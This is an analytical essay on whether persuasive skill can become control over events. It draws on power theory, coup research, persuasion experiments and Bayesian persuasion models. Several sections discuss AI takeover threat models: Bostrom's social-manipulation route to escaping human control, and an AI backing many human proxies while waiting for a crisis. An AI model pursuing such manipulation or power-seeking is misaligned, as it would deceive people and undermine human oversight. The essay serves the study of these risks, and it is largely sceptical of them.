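# The limits of persuasion as a route to controlling outcomes in the world

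## What persuasion is, and what it would mean for it to control events

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force, threats or payment. The idea that persuasion can bring power is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the idea that leaders might win and keep power through what people would now call manipulation goes back at least to the ancient Greek figures Callicles and Thrasymachus, and Machiavelli recommended such tactics in detail. Chatbots can now shift people's political views by arguing with them, and some accounts of catastrophic risk suppose that an AI system good enough at persuasion could use it to control events. Whether it could depends on what else has to happen, after people are persuaded, for events to change.

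Suppose a speaker can persuade anyone she talks to. She wants her river town to build a flood wall on a stretch she has chosen, and she wants it to be standing in thirty years. She persuades the mayor within an hour and the councillors by the end of the week, but the project can still fail. The engineers, whom she has also persuaded, may drill and find peat where the wall should stand. The contractor may go bankrupt. The mayor may lose the next election to someone the speaker has never met, elected by voters she has never met. She can talk to each new person as problems arise, if she hears of the problems in time and the person agrees to see her, but talking won't remove the peat. She may also have chosen the wrong stretch of river. In that case her ability makes things worse, because she has won over everyone who might have pointed out the mistake.

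### Persuasion and its neighbours

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, sort influence into coercion, exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion, which the listener could at least in theory resist. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, if it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Other manipulation, such as playing on someone's guilt, may not plant a false belief.

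Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion more narrowly, as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and excludes manipulation. That definition works well for moral questions, but the wider one is more useful for questions about control, because a speaker who wants a particular outcome has no reason to avoid lying, and a limit that applied only to honest speakers would not be reassuring.

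Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some say it bypasses a person's reasoning, some treat it as trickery and some as pressure. Each account misses cases that the others catch. The trickery account, for example, misses a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion. Coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

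Coercion gets someone to act by force or by a threat to make them worse off. Trade gets them to act by an offer to make them better off, in money or favours, and a bribe is a trade that somebody's duties forbid. Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer depends on what it is compared with. Kiener, in *Coercion*, retells Robert Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating in return for some act. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the owner morally owes the slave.

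A real case can fit several of the definitions at once. A car salesman shows a customer the service history, which is rational persuasion if the papers are genuine. He mentions another buyer coming at four, which is deception if he has invented her. Then he takes £500 off the price, which is trade. The customer buys the car, but an observer couldn't tell which of these led to the sale. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body.

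Blackmail is hard to classify when the blackmailer threatens to report a man's crimes, because reporting crimes is legitimate and takes nothing from the man that he has a right to. Kiener notes that some philosophers still call the proposal illegitimate because it ties a legitimate act to an improper demand. For questions about persuasion, it is enough that the man gives in because of what will happen if he refuses, and sees no more merit in the demand than he did before. The blackmailer's power over him comes from the evidence. If the blackmailer has no evidence and is bluffing, the man acts on a false belief that the blackmailer's words created, and the case is closer to deception, where verbal skill matters again.

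A trusted doctor raises a different problem. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures state the same fact. The doctor has to choose one wording or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on whether she manipulates the patient if she deliberately picks the more effective one. Or suppose she makes clear that she will be upset if he refuses a drug, and he takes it, unconvinced, to stay on good terms with her. The medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King class that as manipulation by pressure. In both cases, much of her influence comes from her standing. A stranger on a bus could say the same things without effect, so part of what looks like skill is trust she had already earned through her training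 and record.

The last case is an adviser who tells a minister only selected truths. The minister may reason faultlessly from them to the conclusion the adviser wanted. Each statement counts as rational persuasion because it supplies a relevant fact, but together the statements misrepresent the situation. The adviser is manipulating the minister if he leaves facts out precisely because the minister would have given them weight. Only someone who already knows the missing facts can detect this.

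Bribes and threats often work better than argument, but crediting them to a persuader's skill would settle the question of control by definition. The dispute is about whether skill with words leads to control over events, and a speaker who starts with money or troops already has some of that control. Someone with a million pounds can get many people to do many things, and that influence comes from the money even when the offer is made in words. Similarly, large-scale coercion needs the kind of power that states and other forceful agents possess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion. A speaker might talk people out of their money and then spend it, but any step of that plan could fail, so the claim that it would work needs its own argument.

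### Power over people and control of outcomes

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), gave a definition simple enough to calculate with. One person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities,

M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the chance that the second person does the thing if the first acts, and p₂ the chance if the first does not. His example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. Dahl supposes that he asks Jones politely to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred. Then he threatens to fail Jones in the course, and it rises to 99 in a hundred. His power over Jones's reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. All of it rests on the right to fail him, which Dahl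 calls the base of the power; the threat is the means. The polite request, the only attempt at persuasion in the story, scores zero.

Subtracting what would have happened anyway avoids mistaking compliance for power. If a man on a street corner tells every driver to keep to the right, they will all comply, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who directs traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because they would not otherwise have turned.

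A discussion of persuasion must distinguish "power", "influence" and "control", which Dahl used interchangeably. Control of an outcome is the ability to bring about a chosen result and keep it in place despite resistance, mistakes and surprises, and a person can have it without power over anybody. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions and found that some measured power over people and others power over events, which he called "quite different potentials". He imagined three people with equal chances to settle an outcome and no means of influencing each other. Each has no power on Dahl's measure but a power of one third on a measure by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, which counts how often a voter would be the one to complete a winning majority.

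A speaker can also have power over a person without having power over the outcome. If she turns one legislator from a certain no to a certain yes, her power over him is 1, the highest the scale allows, but the bill may still fail, by 59 votes to 41 instead of 60 to 40. Riker thought that more power over people could even mean less power over outcomes, since people have a reason to combine against someone known to be able to punish them. A speaker known to be able to persuade anyone might well have the same problem, though Riker did not consider that case.

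A speaker can also appear to control an outcome that she merely wanted. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out Brian Barry's terms for distinguishing the two. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you do try, and an actor has more power the more opposition she can overcome. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Lukes and Haglund are sceptical of how Keith Dowding later developed these ideas. They argue that chance alone is a poor explanation when outcomes suit the same group year after year, and that powerful groups, among other things, shape what other people believe their own interests to be. This counts in favour of persuasion as an instrument of power, but the groups they describe use media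 access and other resources that most speakers lack.

### Three claims inside "persuasion without limit"

People who speak of unlimited persuasion may mean any of these:

- **Unlimited effect on one person.** For any listener and any belief or act, some conversation would bring that listener round. (Superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans, comes in degrees, and this is the far end.)
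- **Unlimited reach across a population.** The speaker can get through to as many people as she likes, including those who would rather not listen.
- **Unlimited control over what follows.** Whatever outcome the speaker picks comes about, and stays, because of whom she has persuaded.

Each can be true while the others are false. A human speaker with unlimited effect who converted ten people a day would need more than 16,000 years to convert a country of 60 million. A machine that holds millions of conversations at once does not have this limit, but people still have to take part in them. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. A national broadcaster usually has reach without much effect, since nearly everyone hears it but it influences each listener very little. That small influence can still decide a close election, so a large result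 does not require much power over any one person. A speaker with unlimited effect and reach could make a whole country sincerely want a good harvest, but the crops could still fail for lack of rain.

Dahl faced a similar problem when he tried to rank people by power. He could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, with a probability close to one. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought there was no answer to which of them had more power, because the number of people, the range of things they will do and the change in probability do not combine into one scale. People are also not interchangeable, so persuading 49 undergraduates about federal aid to education is not the same as persuading 49 senators. The statement that one system is "twice as persuasive" as another is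 likewise incomplete unless it specifies over whom, about what and by which measure.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Experiments on persuasion mostly address its effect on one person. Like Dahl's measure, they subtract what happens without the persuader from what happens with one. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a given conversation, so researchers recruit many people and randomly assign them to meet the persuader or join a comparison group. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, and the difference between them afterwards is the persuasive effect. These experiments take exposure for granted because the participants have agreed to talk, usually for pay. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who would have refused or left the conversation.

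What a persuasion study measures depends on what its comparison group does. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how language models influence users' views, gave each participant a 75% chance of discussing a policy proposal with a chatbot and a 25% chance of chatting with it about travel. Half of the twelve topics concerned dealings between people and chatbots, so using a chatbot might itself have changed participants' views. If the comparison group hadn't used one, the study couldn't have separated that effect from the effect of the arguments.

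Researchers commonly measure attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) rated three items on one political issue, had a conversation or read a fixed message, and immediately rated the same items again. One unit on such a scale is called a percentage point. For actions, a percentage point means that one more person in every hundred acts. Simon compares a shift of about ten points on the attitude scale to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

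Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 people talk to a persuader and average 58 afterwards, while 500 in a comparison group average 51. The effect is 7 percentage points. Whether that is large depends on how much people's opinions varied to begin with. The standard deviation measures this variation, and is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. If it is 25 points, the effect is 7/25 = 0.28 standard deviations, which can be compared with results from studies that used other scales. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, since one group may have happened to include a few more enthusiasts. The standard error measures this uncertainty, and here it is 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of the estimate, from 3.9 to 10.1. If researchers reran the experiment many times and computed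 an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. The average doesn't show whether everybody moved by 7 points or one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't move, which matters a good deal for claims about unlimited effect.

Researchers preregister a study by filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so that they cannot later pick out whichever result looks best. If a study measures six independent outcomes, each with a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive, it will show at least one apparent success by chance about a quarter of the time, even if the persuader has no effect.

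Finally, changing someone's attitude does not necessarily change their behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tests the two in separate experiments, one on opinions and one on real donations to charity, and cites earlier work in which an AI system's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The conversation that changes opinions most may therefore not be the one that gets people to act. A donation is also a single act, whereas the mayor of the river town has to choose the wall again in every budget.

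Neither sort of measure separates honest from dishonest influence, because both combine the effects of whatever worked. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers instructed the language model to get people to sign a petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. In the charity experiment, donors rated their conversation partner on emotional activation and anticipated regret as well as on the information it gave them.

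## The argument that persuasion can become power over events

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual source for the idea that an AI system could use persuasion to gain control of events. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to a system trying to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and get people to do what it wants. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so being more persuasive than any one human would not be enough. He also doesn't rely on persuasion alone,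 since he lists overcoming opposition as a use of strategizing, and in his takeover scenario the system may have acquired all six superpowers before it starts planning in secret.

In a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), OpenAI's head Sam Altman said he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", without saying which. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. If Altman is right about the order, there will be a period in which a system can out-talk anyone but cannot out-plan or out-hack everyone. During that period, it would matter a great deal whether persuasion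 alone is enough to control events.

The case that it is enough has four premises:

1. Governing people depends on their cooperation, and their cooperation depends on what they believe.
2. A few human beings have talked their way to the command of states.
3. Persuasive skill well above that of the best humans is possible.
4. Nothing else that such a persuader would need is scarce.

### Rule depends on opinion

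David Hume found it surprising that a few people so easily govern the many. He argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, because the governed always have more physical force. He thought this was true even of tyrannies. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects about like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". The opinions Hume had in mind were that the government benefits the public, that the ruler has a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property.

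Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, looked at what happens when that support is withdrawn. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but the advantage lasts only as long as soldiers are prepared to use them. In the Hungarian Revolution, the weapons changed hands within hours. Arendt concluded that obedience depends on opinion and on how many people share it. She allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased without having to persuade anybody. The premise therefore holds only while human beings do the enforcing.

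Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, turned the same idea into advice. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* he lists what a ruler needs, such as money, manpower, skills, administrators, police and courts, and points out that all of it depends on people who could stop cooperating, including the ruler's own paid staff. If enough of them refuse, and keep refusing despite punishment, the regime is near its end.

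Sharp's theory gives the argument less support than it might seem to, because he was explaining how to stop a ruler. If half of a country's railway workers stay at home, the trains stop, but running the trains to a new timetable takes nearly all of the workers, each doing a particular job at a particular time. A persuader who wants a particular outcome usually needs this second, coordinated kind of cooperation. Sharp also thought that individuals rarely change events through personal persuasion, since a ruler feels the loss of cooperation when whole groups and institutions withdraw it together.

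The main objection to the premise is that people also obey from fear, for pay and out of habit. Sharp agreed, and according to *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, his reasons for obedience include habit, fear of sanctions and self-interest, as well as moral obligation, identification with the ruler, indifference and lack of self-confidence. A tax official who goes to work out of habit and because he needs the salary may keep doing so even after someone convinces him that the finance minister is a fraud.

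Hume replied that fear and reward are secondary. A tyrant can physically overpower only a few people himself. Everyone else fears those who would carry out his orders, so his power over them depends on what they presume others think. Similarly, a promised reward attracts people only if they expect the person promising it to have the authority to deliver it. Fear and reward thus work through beliefs about what other people will do, and a persuader can try to change those beliefs. Habit fits this reply less well, since someone acting from habit may not be predicting anything.

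The most detailed evidence for Hume's reply comes from *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their politics had little to do with which side they took. They joined the side they expected to win, for their own sake and that of their soldiers.

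A small calculation with invented numbers shows why politics might matter so little. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs an officer 100 units, and that siding with the government, which he prefers, is worth v units to him whatever happens. He thinks the coup will succeed with probability q. Joining it costs him 100(1 − q) on average, and staying loyal costs him 100q − v. He therefore joins if

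q > (100 + v)/200.

A soldier with no preference between the two sides joins the coup when he thinks its chances exceed 50%. A mild preference for the government, v = 5, raises that threshold only to 52.5%. Someone could spend weeks changing his politics to move the threshold by two and a half points, or could convince him in a minute that three regiments have already joined the coup. This is why plotters seize radio stations. "You make a broadcast which says, we have already succeeded," Singh said in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*.

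Such claims can decide the outcome even when they are false. Orbach retells Singh's account of the failed Soviet coup of 1991, in which the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread word that many officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the attack on parliament.

Orbach doubts that loyalty and ideology matter as little as Singh thinks, partly because seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had begun to think that a group of rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down, and nobody who mattered could support it any longer. In the calculation above, an officer with such reverence has a v of 100 or more, and no news about the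 other regiments would persuade him to join. Ideology also affects which claims people will believe. The officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 kept telling their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but this stopped being credible once people knew he had survived.

Singh's work therefore supports the premise, but it describes a rather specialised skill. The persuader has to make many people believe the same thing about each other at once, before the other side convinces them of the opposite. Generals are better placed to do this than gifted speakers, and Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher rank. Access to an audience matters too. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a major television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks and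 the coup failed. Capozza's *When Coups Win* presents a model in which weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra numbers add nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Arendt's emphasis on numbers. If Capozza is right, the opinions that count at the decisive moment belong to a small group of officers whom most speakers would struggle to reach.

Hume also saw that opinion limits the rulers it supports. In *Of the Origin of Government*, he observed that the sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose a new tax, while the king of France could tax as he pleased but would endanger himself by going after people's lives. Power founded on opinion, he wrote, can't overturn other opinions as deeply rooted as belief in the ruler's right to rule. This limit would be weaker for someone who could change deeply rooted opinions by talking, so the argument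 that persuasion can become power over events depends heavily on how far persuasive skill can go.

### People who talked their way to the top

Hitler was a corporal without money when he joined a party of a few dozen members in 1919, and in 1933 he became chancellor of Germany. Lenin returned from exile in April 1917 and headed the government by November. Napoleon Bonaparte is a poor example of the power of talk, though people who make this argument often cite him, because he was already a famous general when he seized power in 1799. Once in office, dictators could order whole populations to build factories and weapons. Rivals, officials and the economy constrained them, but Stalin still obtained an atomic bomb. A persuasive AI system could pick an ambitious person and help them take power, without having to become a dictator itself.

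The natural objection is that circumstances chose these men. Lenin had spent years achieving little before the First World War broke the Russian state, and Germany after 1918 had plenty of other nationalist agitators. Arendt thought it a mistake to suppose that anyone "makes" a revolution by following a plan. On her account revolutions become possible when the existing power has already disintegrated. A list of successful demagogues also leaves out everyone who had the same gifts and failed, so it says little about the odds. (Whether Hitler's speeches even won him many votes is a separate question, on which there is direct evidence.)

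One reply is that the winners were not simply lucky. Hitler and Lenin both wanted power unusually badly and wrote about their plans years in advance. Such ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, which suggests that pursuing power helps. It does, but the odds for those who try could still be tiny, as they are for people who buy lottery tickets.

A better reply is that an AI system could try much more often than a person can. It could wait for a crisis, back many human proxies at once, and shift its help to whichever made progress. Arendt's essay offers some support for waiting. A student revolt in France in 1968 was enough to bring the system of government to the edge of collapse, but nobody except de Gaulle was ready to take responsibility for power, and a patient backer could have prepared someone to do so.

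The two parts of this plan, using many proxies and waiting for a crisis, deal with different kinds of luck. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each proxy has a 1% chance of coming to power. If 200 proxies had independent chances, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But their chances aren't independent if they all need the same crisis. Suppose a suitable crisis has a 20% chance of happening in a given decade, and each proxy has a 5% chance of winning if it does. Each proxy still has a 1% chance overall, but the probability that at least one of the 200 succeeds can't exceed 20%, because there is an 80% chance that no crisis occurs. Adding proxies can't raise that limit, but waiting can, since the probability of at least one crisis over five such decades is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

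Leaving aside whether other people would notice and push back, the reply does weaken the objection from luck. But a backer who spreads her bets has to accept whichever proxy benefits from the crisis, in whichever country it happens, and that person will have his own aims. She is more likely to have a friend in power somewhere, but she has less control over what he does with that power, and the original argument was about controlling a chosen outcome.

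### Room above the best human persuaders

One argument that a system could persuade better than any human is that it could combine talents no single person has. One preacher is good with the grieving and one salesman with the ambitious, but each fails with most other people. A system that could do what each of them does, and could tell which approach suited each listener, would persuade more people than either, even if it preached no better than the preacher. Suppose that each of ten persuaders can win over 30% of listeners, and that these groups overlap only by chance. Then at least one of the ten would succeed with about 97% of listeners (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If instead 40% of people resist all ten, combining them can't get past 60%. The argument therefore depends in large part on how much persuaders' successes overlap, and famous cases don't settle that. Some of those cases also involved more than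 talk. Charles Manson, for example, used drugs as well as words on his followers.

An artificial persuader also wouldn't get tired or lose its temper, and it could spend a long time, by human standards, on each reply. It could draft a thousand replies, test them on a simulation of the listener and send the one that scored best. But if the simulated listener differs from the real one, then the more replies the system tries, the more likely it is that the reply that scored best did so because of an error in the simulation.

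The objection from evolution is that humans have been under pressure to persuade each other for as long as they have had language, because influence over others brought allies and mates, while there was no comparable pressure to do advanced mathematics. People may therefore be close to the limit in persuasion and nowhere near it in mathematics. The argument is reasonable, but natural selection worked with small brains, short lives and one conversation at a time. Technology can also exceed what selection produced, as a bicycle does with running. Unlike running, though, persuasion can meet resistance. If selection made people better at persuading, it presumably also made them better at resisting, and those defences might cap the effect of any persuader, however clever. Evolution alone doesn't show where that cap would be.

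A more practical objection is that persuasion is hard to learn by trial and error. A system learning to program can run its code and find out at once whether it works. A system learning to persuade needs real people, who take time and cost money, and the result that matters may come months later. The results are also noisy. If opinions on an attitude scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the true effects of two conversational tactics differ by one point, an experimenter would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² = 9,800 people for each tactic to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Asking people their views beforehand could cut the number several times over, but the experiment would still need many people to detect one small difference.

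AI systems could learn to persuade without much direct practice on people. AI companies hold enormous numbers of chat records, including some in which users say the chatbot changed their minds. Systems could also practise on each other. Social skill might come with general intelligence, or a system might persuade mostly by knowing more facts than the listener, which takes less practice. None of these fully replaces direct practice on people. The chat records, for example, come from people who had already chosen to listen, and a user who writes "you convinced me" may not act on it.

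If practice really is the bottleneck, Altman's order could be the wrong way round, with systems becoming superhuman at mathematics and programming long before they are far better than humans at persuasion. However, Tadepalli accepts that the best AI systems already out-persuade human experts in experiments, while doubting that this has had much effect elsewhere. The premise is therefore true in a modest sense, for willing participants in text conversations. Bostrom's sense is much stronger, because it requires one system to outdo everyone else combined, and no experiment has tested anything like that.

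### Nothing else scarce is needed

The fourth premise is easy to leave unstated. It is that everything needed to achieve and maintain the chosen outcome, apart from persuasive skill, is either already available to the persuader or belongs to people who would supply enough of it in time if she talked to them.

The argument is somewhat plausible because other people control so much of what a person might need, including money and troops. Expertise can also be borrowed. *Superintelligence 8* suggests that a system with superhuman social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help make it more intelligent, and so gain the abilities it lacked. Persuasion would then be a way to get Bostrom's other five superpowers.

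The computer scientist Ernest Davis has questioned the assumption behind this, that a large gain in ability brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis replied, in a review quoted in the same guide, that much larger increases in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that the difference between a supercomputer and a human may be like the difference between an elephant and a mouse.

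The first three premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. In the river town, winning over the engineers could not remove the peat. A persuader who wanted to double a poor country's income could have everyone's cooperation and still fail if nobody knew which policies would work. She might also fail because people won't take her call, because a rival is just as persuasive, or because she has too little time, as in the plot against Hitler, which collapsed within a day. A plan that needs only a few listeners, such as the heads of AI companies, would run into some of these problems less often, but those listeners would still have to be able to deliver the result.

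Hume's own example was the British crown, which had great influence over elections but used it only once in seven years. If the crown had to win people over for every vote in Parliament, he thought, it would soon use up that influence, and "no skill, popularity, or revenue, could support it". He was thinking of a king with a limited number of favours and courtiers. A machine that can talk to everyone every day might not exhaust its influence in the same way, as long as people kept listening.

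A last calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on this premise. Suppose a plan needs successful persuasion and four other things, each with an independent 70% chance of being available when the persuader needs it. If she has a 90% chance of persuading the necessary people, the plan works about 22% of the time (0.9 × 0.7⁴). Perfect persuasion raises that to 24%. But if she can also persuade people to supply the other four things, so that each becomes 95% likely, perfect persuasion raises the plan's chances to 81%. People who disagree about whether persuasion brings control could agree about how persuasive a system is and still disagree about which of these calculations is closer to the truth.

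## What a rational listener can be made to believe

How far a speaker can change a person's mind depends on the listener as well as the speaker's skill. Economists have calculated the limit exactly for one kind of listener. She starts with an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true (her prior) and revises it correctly when she hears something new (the result is her posterior). She also knows what the speaker wants and how he decides what to tell her. Nobody is like this all the time, but the calculation shows which human failings a very persuasive speaker would have to exploit.

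### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result. The judge knows what he chose and why.

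If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If he investigates so thoroughly that no doubt remains, she convicts only the guilty 30%. He gets the most convictions with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and incriminates innocent ones with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, this test incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of the people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict them. If the test incriminated any more innocent people, her estimate of the probability of guilt would drop below 50% and she would acquit everyone. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

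The prosecutor gains because the judge must either convict or acquit. He doesn't need her to be sure of guilt when she convicts, and he loses nothing if she is certain of innocence when she acquits. If she imposed a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever he investigated.

### The general limit

A rational listener's estimate after hearing a message must, on average, equal her estimate before it. If she expected the message to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge starts with a 30% estimate that the defendant is guilty. After hearing the prosecutor's evidence, her estimate is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, which still averages 30% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that keeping this average fixed is the only restriction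 that correct updating places on what a speaker can do.

Now take any listener with prior p who acts only if her posterior reaches some higher threshold t. Call the probability that she acts A. Her posterior is at least t when she acts and at least zero when she doesn't, so

p ≥ A × t + (1 − A) × 0, and therefore A ≤ p/t.

The limit for the judge is 0.3/0.5 = 60%, which the prosecutor reaches. A listener who thinks a claim has a one in a thousand chance of being true, and who will act on it only if she is at least 99% sure, acts at most 0.001/0.99 of the time, or about 0.1%, however skilled the speaker is. Talking longer doesn't raise this limit, even if she acts as soon as her estimate reaches 99%, because her estimate when the conversation stops must still average 0.001.

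The limit is much tighter if the claim is false. The same reasoning shows that a speaker can convince her of a false claim with probability at most

p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/t.

The judge convicts 3/7 of innocent defendants. The sceptical listener accepts only about one in 100,000 false claims, so nearly all of the 0.1% of claims that convince her are true. A speaker whose claim is true and who can prove it will convince her every time.

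The threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose the listener gains G by acting if the claim is true and loses L if it is false. She should act once her estimate reaches L/(G + L), so a threshold of 99% means that she has 99 times as much to lose as to gain. A person might sign a petition on a hunch because she has little to lose. The limit is tightest for drastic acts that the listener would bitterly regret if she were wrong, and somebody trying to take control of events would probably need listeners to take some of those.

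The prosecutor in the example can't lie or hide a result, and this restriction favours him. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives him more than committing in advance to report whatever he finds. Being free to lie wouldn't help him, because a rational listener would know that he was free to lie, so the p/t limit also applies to persuaders who can lie.

### When the speaker can say anything

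Without that commitment, the prosecutor's conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero. If he could announce "guilty" without penalty and nobody could check, he would do so in every case, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone.

Economists call costless, uncheckable statements cheap talk. Such statements can still convey some information if the speaker's and listener's interests overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker then reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

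Suppose a consultant knows how much the river town should spend on its flood wall. The right amount is between nothing and £1 million, and the council initially thinks every amount in that range is equally likely. The council wants to spend the right amount, and the consultant wants it to spend £100,000 more. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the distance between the spending and their target. If the council took his figures at face value, he would add £100,000 to each one. Once the council learned to subtract £100,000, he would have a reason to add more, so exact figures can't stay credible.

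He can still credibly say "low" or "high". Measure money in millions, let b be his bias and let c be the point at which "low" becomes "high". The council spends the middle of whichever range he names, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. If the right amount is exactly c, he must have no preference between the two messages, since otherwise he would misreport amounts close to c. His own favourite amount, c + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the council's two responses:

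c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the council spends either £150,000 or £650,000. A consultant who knows that the right amount is £300,000 wants the council to spend £400,000, which is £250,000 away from both figures.

If there are more than two messages, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the consultant's bias, and N messages fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.1, two messages fit (0.4) but three do not (1.2). The bias must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four, as *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) sets out. If b is 0.25 or more, the council learns nothing from what the consultant says, however eloquent it is.

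Actual speakers reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the consultant's position and collected 39,569 messages. On a scale from 0 (a message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals everything), the models averaged about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the theory allows 0.18. They mostly stated the true number plus their bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gains the speaker nothing. Instructing the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers told them how many intervals the theory predicts, the models built for step-by-step reasoning often named the correct interval, so they seem able to play strategically but don't by default. Earlier laboratory experiments found that people also tend to reveal more than the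 theory predicts.

### Rival speakers

Suppose the defence lawyer can also order tests, and all results are public. If the judge thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50% but isn't certain, the defence gains from ordering another test, because it might lead to an acquittal and at worst the judge convicts, as she would have anyway. If she thinks the probability is above zero but below 50%, the prosecutor gains from another test, since it might lead to a conviction and she would otherwise acquit. Neither can withdraw a public result, so one of them always has a reason to order another test until the judge knows the truth. She then convicts the guilty 30% and nobody else, so the prosecutor loses everything he gained by designing the evidence.

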